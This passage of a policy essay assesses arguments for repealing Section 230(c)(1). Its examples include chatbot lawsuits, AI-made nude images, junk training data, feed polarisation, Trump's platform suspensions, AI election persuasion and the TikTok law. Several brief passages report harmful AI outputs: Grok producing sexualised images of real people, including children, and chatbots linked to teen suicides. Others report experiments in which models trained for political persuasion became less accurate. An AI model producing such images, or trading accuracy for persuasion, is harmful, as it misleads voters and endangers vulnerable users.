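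Those who think the shield applies argue that a model only predicts likely words from other people's text and the user's prompt. Search engines' autocomplete does something similar, and two federal trial courts have shielded it. The argument describes models fairly, but it doesn't identify "another" provider who made the false statement. Where no other provider did, Franks's reading seems right.

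Early rulings on chatbots dealt with other questions. Walters lost partly because the journalist who received the false answer had seen ChatGPT's warnings and did not believe the answer. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230. Neither did Character.AI when a mother sued it after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company invoked the First Amendment, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Two months earlier, in *Questions For the Record* (2025), Leary had used chatbot apps as an example of an industry with near-absolute immunity in practice. The Florida ruling suggests that chatbot makers have less protection than she feared.

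Her fear was still reasonable, because AI developers continue to use Section 230 as a defence. In November 2025 OpenAI invoked it in response to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT.

Congress could settle whether Section 230 covers generative AI by explicitly excluding it, but would have to word the exclusion carefully. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed one in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, their bill would have removed Section 230's protection from any claim involving a platform's use of generative AI, as well as from claims against AI developers. A forum that used AI to translate a defamatory post accurately might have lost its protection for the post. The bill expired at the end of that Congress. In September 2025, Hawley and Durbin introduced a different bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would let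 people sue AI developers under federal product liability law.

Calls for a clear exclusion have continued. Delaune (2025), who heads the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, told senators that a generative AI product creates content jointly with its user, so Section 230 does not protect it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress in March 2026 to make clear that chatbots are not covered. He argued that the law assumes active users and passive websites, whereas a chatbot's user only provides a prompt, according to Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026). Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, looks to the courts instead.

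When a congressman asked whether any generative AI models had guardrails against producing child abuse material, Szabo (2024) replied "All of them" on behalf of the technology trade association NetChoice, in *NetChoice Response to QFR House Oversight*. That answer was too confident, given that in January 2026 users of X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people, including children, in photographs.

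### One fake image

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph to an AI app, which turns it into a nude image of her. He posts the image on a social network. The network recommends it to other people, and some of them repost it.

| Whom she might sue | Under present law | With (c)(1) deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The man | No shield | No change |
| The app's maker | Probably no shield | Certainly no shield |
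| The network, for hosting the image | Shielded from most claims for damages, but must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request | No shield; she would probably have to show that it knew or should have known |
| The network, for recommending it | Appeals courts disagree | No shield; she would still have to prove her claim |
| People who repost it | Shielded from most civil claims, but not from prosecution | No shield |

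Repeal would barely change the app's position. The nudity makes the image unlawful, and the app supplied it, so a court should already find a material contribution today. If the man had instead got around the filters of a general image model, its maker would have a better defence, mainly that it took reasonable care. It could argue that with or without (c)(1).

Deleting (c)(1) would matter much more for the network. The Take It Down Act gives the woman no right to damages from the network, even if the network ignores her request, and (c)(1) blocks most other claims. Without (c)(1), she could argue that the network knew about the image and left it up. At the hearing, Franks cited fake nude images of Taylor Swift that drew about 27 million views on X before the company got them under control. People who repost the image would also lose their protection, because (c)(1) covers users as well as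 companies.

None of this depends on AI, however. The woman would have the same claims against the network if the man had used Photoshop. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a case over fake investment advertisements that used real advisers' faces, and Meta could raise the same defence whether or not the scammers used AI. Generative AI strengthens the case for changing platforms' liability because it makes such fakes easy to make and common, but it doesn't create a gap in the law that only repeal could close.

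The result could differ when one company both makes and hosts the image, as with Grok on X. On Franks's reading, that company couldn't use (c)(1) as a defense for the image at all, because its own model helped create it.

### Junk text and American AI

Stanger's most unusual argument is about training data. She told the subcommittee that social media can succeed commercially even if its content is nonsense, but AI can't. She wrote in her testimony that the attention business fostered by Section 230 produces "stupendous quantities of poor-quality data", and that a model can tolerate only a limited amount of it. She concluded that American leadership in generative AI depends on repeal.

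Masnick rejects the premise, as he did in his reply to the Wired essay. He argued in Techdirt that algorithms arrived because people faced more material than they could sort through, and that finding quality at that scale requires one. Even if he is wrong about the cause, deleting (c)(1) wouldn't remove much junk, because repetitive, boastful or misleading posts are usually lawful. Posts could even get worse if fear of liability led platforms to stop looking at them.

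Stanger's claim that junk harms models has better support. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four language models on posts from X. In one version of the experiment, they counted short, very popular posts as junk and compared them with an equal amount of text from longer, less popular posts. As the share of junk rose from zero to 100%, accuracy on a test of school science questions fell from 74.9% to 57.2%, and the score on finding the most common words in a long text fell from 84.4 to 52.3. A post's popularity predicted the damage better than its length did, which fits Stanger's complaint about engagement. Further training on cleaner data repaired only part of the damage.

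The largest drops came from fairly small models given only junk in this extra round of training, whereas developers of commercial models filter their training data. Penedo and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used software to select the most educational pages from a large collection of web text. A model trained on the selected pages scored 37% on a broad academic exam, against 33% for one trained on the wider collection. On science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. A society can therefore produce a lot of junk and still have good AI, provided it also produces enough good text and developers can tell the two apart.

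Some of that good text comes from sites that (c)(1) protects, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and the programming forum Stack Overflow, which publish what their users write. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its posts. If repeal made such sites more cautious, or bankrupted the smaller ones, developers might lose more good text than junk.

Stanger's argument is weakest where it moves from better data to American leadership. Chinese developers can train on much the same public web, including American social media, so any harm that Section 230 does to that text affects both countries' models. The law has stayed in force since Stanger testified, and in December 2026 the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. American leadership hasn't depended on repeal so far, though these companies' models might be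 even better if the web contained less junk.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, suggested a more direct connection at the hearing when he asked whether clarifying Section 230 could push AI developers to invest in better training data. He had recently heard developers speak at a conference, where some were reluctant to discuss their training data but very clear that they didn't want liability for what their models produced.

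Leary mentioned a Stanford study that found child abuse images in the training data of a generative AI system. The data set, LAION-5B, was a collection of links to billions of captioned images. Its makers withdrew it and later released a cleaned version. A developer that faces lawsuits over what its model produces has a strong reason to check the training data. Congress could probably secure that incentive by excluding AI output from (c)(1), without changing the rules for Yelp or Wikipedia.

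## Elections, public debate and foreign interference

Stanger told Congress that the health of liberal democracy "will be irreparably compromised" if Section 230 persists in the age of AI. She thought platforms were already damaging debate among Americans, and she expected foreign governments to use the platforms and AI against American elections.

### The virtual public square

In *Daedalus*, Stanger starts from James Madison's argument that rival factions in a republic as large as the United States would keep each other in check. She thinks social media removed this check by moving national debate into a single "virtual public square" that private companies control. A newspaper gave every reader the same edition, but these companies decide who sees each post based on advertising revenue. She argues that because outrage holds attention, moderates lose their audience to the extremes.

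Masnick replies in Techdirt that before the internet most people could reach only friends, relatives and colleagues unless a publisher or broadcaster gave them access. This is a fair warning against nostalgia, but Stanger's complaint is about who now decides which speech is amplified, and it applies even if more people can speak.

Stanger's model for reform is the fairness doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and air opposing views. The doctrine is a poor fit for websites because, as Masnick points out, the Supreme Court accepted it on the grounds that the government licenses the airwaves, and websites need no such licence. Deleting Section 230(c)(1) also wouldn't legally make a platform a public square. In 2019, in a case about a Manhattan cable channel, the Court held that a private company doesn't take on the government's First Amendment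 duties just by opening a forum for other people's speech.

### Do feeds polarise people?

Good evidence supports the claim that engagement ranking favours outrage. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest posts. The users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose.

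It is less clear how much this changes people. Before and after the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues gave random groups of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. They reported the results in *Science* in 2023. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less uncivil content and more from moderate friends, which fits Stanger's view that ranking squeezes out the middle. It also contained more from untrustworthy sources. Polarisation did not measurably change. (Facebook was running emergency election measures for part of that time, so its ordinary feed may have been tamer than usual.)

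Later experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), also in *Science*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing people more or less partisan hostility moved their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved opinions on some issues to the right, but did not measurably increase dislike of the other party. Switching the algorithm off didn't produce the opposite shift, apparently because people kept following the accounts they had found through it.

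Ranking can therefore shift attitudes a little within weeks, and might shift them more over years. It can't fully explain American polarisation, because Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

Section 230(c)(1) contributes to these harms only indirectly, because the incentive to promote anger comes from advertising. Without (c)(1), a platform could be held liable for promoting a defamatory post, but it could still promote angry posts that are lawful.

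### Facebook, Twitter and Donald Trump

Stanger also argues that companies bend their own rules to grow. According to Miller's transcript, she told Pallone that moderation in practice depends heavily on political events and on what rivals do. She gives two examples in her *Daedalus* essay, both involving Donald Trump.

Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the Capitol. It referred the decision to its Oversight Board, a panel it had created to review its moderation. In May the Board upheld the suspension but called its open-ended length an "indeterminate and standardless penalty", according to Meta's *Case on former President Trump's suspension from Facebook*. The Board gave Facebook six months to respond, and in June the company set the ban at two years. Stanger says that Facebook never produced the clear rules the Board wanted, and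 that it restored Trump's account in February 2023 without justification.

That account is too harsh. The Oversight Board was "encouraged" by Facebook's response in June 2021 and noted that the company had set Trump's penalty on time. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, publicly explained the reinstatement in January 2023. Axios' *Facebook to reinstate Trump* (2023) describes new rules that let Meta restrict a public figure's account for one month to two years over violations during civil unrest. The board credited Meta with "significant progress" but asked for more detail on how the company had assessed the risk to public safety and how it would grade violations.

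Meta's later conduct supports Stanger better. In July 2024 it announced that it would drop the special penalties for Trump, citing parity among presidential candidates, according to Axios' *Meta removes Trump account restrictions ahead of 2024 election* (2024). In January 2025, just before Trump's second term, Meta cut fact-checking and relaxed its rules on discussing immigration and gender identity. The Board complained that Meta announced these changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to InnovationAus.

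Stanger's second case comes from Anika Collier Navaroli, the most senior expert on Twitter's US safety policy team in 2020. During a debate that autumn, Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by". Navaroli's team drafted a policy against coded incitement to violence in response. In *Written Testimony of Anika Collier Navaroli* (2023), she recalls that managers still hadn't approved it on 5 January 2021, when a colleague asked them whether someone would have to get shot before the team could remove such tweets. Twitter banned Trump permanently three days later.

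Navaroli also testified that Twitter had deleted the phrase "go back to where you came from" from its abuse policy. Michigan Public (2023) reports this as an example of Twitter changing its rules to allow a Trump post that broke them. Stanger adds that Twitter suspended an account that copied Trump's tweets word for word but took no action against Trump's. Company executives objected that Navaroli had ignored significant steps they had taken against hateful content, but that doesn't explain why Twitter treated the two accounts differently.

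Growth was only part of the motive. Stanger's one good piece of evidence for it is that, weeks after the January 6th attack, Facebook's growth team "urgently" asked the company to lift emergency measures that were slowing membership growth. But she relies on a draft report by House committee staff, *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), and the staff attributed the major platforms' lax enforcement to a long-standing fear of scrutiny from politicians and regulators. They also thought that poor moderation and inconsistent policies had contributed more to the attack than recommendation algorithms.

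Political pressure also helps to explain why, after Trump returned to office, platforms settled his lawsuits over the suspensions. CTV News reports that Meta agreed to pay $25 million and X about $10 million. YouTube later settled for $24.5 million, including payments to other plaintiffs. Legal experts had said that similar suits failed because companies may run their platforms as they see fit. If companies settle even when they have strong defences, exposing them to more lawsuits could give officials more leverage over them.

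Deleting (c)(1) would have done little about the conduct in either case. "Stand back and stand by" was almost certainly lawful, because the First Amendment protects even advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The amendment also gives platforms much of their freedom to enforce their rules unevenly, although (c)(1) helps them get users' lawsuits dismissed early.

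The legal protection matters more for posts that people used to plan the violence. If a police officer injured at the Capitol sued a platform that knew about such posts, (c)(1) would probably block the claim. Without (c)(1), the officer would still have to prove that the platform's inaction made it legally responsible for the attack. *Taamneh* shows how hard that can be, at least under federal terrorism law.

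### AI in elections

Stanger warned Congress that holding the 2024 elections with Section 230 intact and "the possibilities for automated disinformation unlimited" would give America's enemies a weapon. The elections went ahead under the existing law. AI fakes circulated, but they made up a small part of the misinformation that researchers and companies counted.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI in elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and they judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. That figure excludes content the fact-checkers missed, and neither count measures how many votes the fakes changed.

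Some notable fakes relied little on AI or little on platforms. Before the New Hampshire primary, a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden in telephone calls that discouraged people from voting. In October 2024, Russian operatives circulated a video of someone apparently destroying Trump ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. They seem to have staged it with a person and props rather than AI.

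Experiments since then show that AI can influence voters more than it visibly did in 2024. Two months before that year's election, Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points.

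Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make the models less accurate.

These are effects on what people said after conversations they had agreed to have. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and its opponents could use one too. The results are a good reason to worry about future elections, but they don't show that AI has swung one. Deleting (c)(1) also wouldn't do much to reduce these effects, because a campaign's chatbot delivers the campaign's own message, and political persuasion is lawful even when it is misleading.

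In October 2025, early in the midterm campaign, the Republican Senate campaign committee released an AI deepfake of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking words that he had given to a news outlet in print. Section 230(c)(1) protects the platforms that host the video, but not the committee that published it.

Section 230 does restrict what states can require of those platforms. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that made large platforms block or label deceptive election content, because it conflicted with Section 230. Deleting (c)(1) might have saved the law from this challenge, which counts in Stanger's favour. But the same judge struck down a companion law, aimed at people who distribute election deepfakes, under the First Amendment, and the platform law could well have been struck down on the same ground.

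### A stricter standard for foreign posts

Stanger argued that if Section 230 were repealed, platforms could police foreign content more strictly without violating the First Amendment. She compared this to surveillance law, where the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches generally don't protect foreigners abroad. She is partly right, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Americans have a right to receive foreign ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Repeal wouldn't change either rule.

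The government can already act against some foreign interference. Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections, and in 2018 prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, over its 2016 campaign. Section 230 did not prevent those charges. Platforms also work against election interference voluntarily, as Masnick notes in Techdirt.

August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, asked Stanger whether foreign adversaries might try to influence the coming election. According to Miller's transcript, she answered "Yes, absolutely", and said that companies would "behave very differently" without Section 230(c)(1). They might look harder for fake accounts, but a troll who posts a divisive opinion while posing as a Texan usually gives nobody grounds to sue the platform. A special standard for foreign posts would also require platforms to identify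 foreign users, which could reduce the privacy of Americans who post anonymously.

The effect of troll farms is uncertain too. Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Communications*, combined survey answers from about 1,500 Americans with data on what they could have seen on Twitter in 2016. They found that 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and that exposure had no meaningful link to changes in attitudes or voting. They studied one platform and one campaign, so their results don't rule out effects elsewhere.

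### XZ Utils and TikTok

When Latta asked about national security, Stanger brought up XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems use. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years gaining the trust of its maintainer, then hidden a back door in the software. A Microsoft engineer found it in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. Stanger thought China, Russia or North Korea was probably responsible, though investigators have not publicly established who did it.

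Masnick correctly objects that the attack had nothing to do with Section 230. Deleting (c)(1) could at most have exposed GitHub, which hosted the project, to lawsuits for distributing the code, but GitHub had no reason to know about the back door before the engineer found it.

Stanger wrote that if Section 230(c)(1) were repealed, "the digital fentanyl that TikTok represents" could easily be shut down. When Neal Dunn asked her whether Congress might start by excluding companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party from Section 230, she said she preferred to delete (c)(1) for everyone. She also told him that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, promotes wellbeing and test scores and limits the time people spend on it. The best-known limit, 40 minutes a day, applies to children under 14. Masnick answered in Techdirt that the First Amendment, not Section 230, was the obstacle to a ban.

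On 24 April 2024, thirteen days after the hearing, President Biden signed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or lose access to app stores and hosting services. Stanger had endorsed the bill in her answer to Latta. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, while Section 230 was still fully in force.

Masnick was therefore right about which law mattered. He was confident that the First Amendment protected American users of foreign apps, but the Court still upheld the law against TikTok. Stanger was right that the government could act against the app, though it didn't need to repeal Section 230 to do so. The ruling gives little support to her stricter standard for foreign posts, because the justices relied on the risk that China would collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users. They did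 not decide whether the fear of Chinese propaganda alone would have been enough to justify the law.

TikTok was offline for less than a day that weekend, and President Trump then postponed enforcement several times. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of the app's American data and algorithm to a new joint venture, keeping a stake of just under 20%. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15%. The venture promised to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Section 230(c)(1) protects the venture as it does any other platform.
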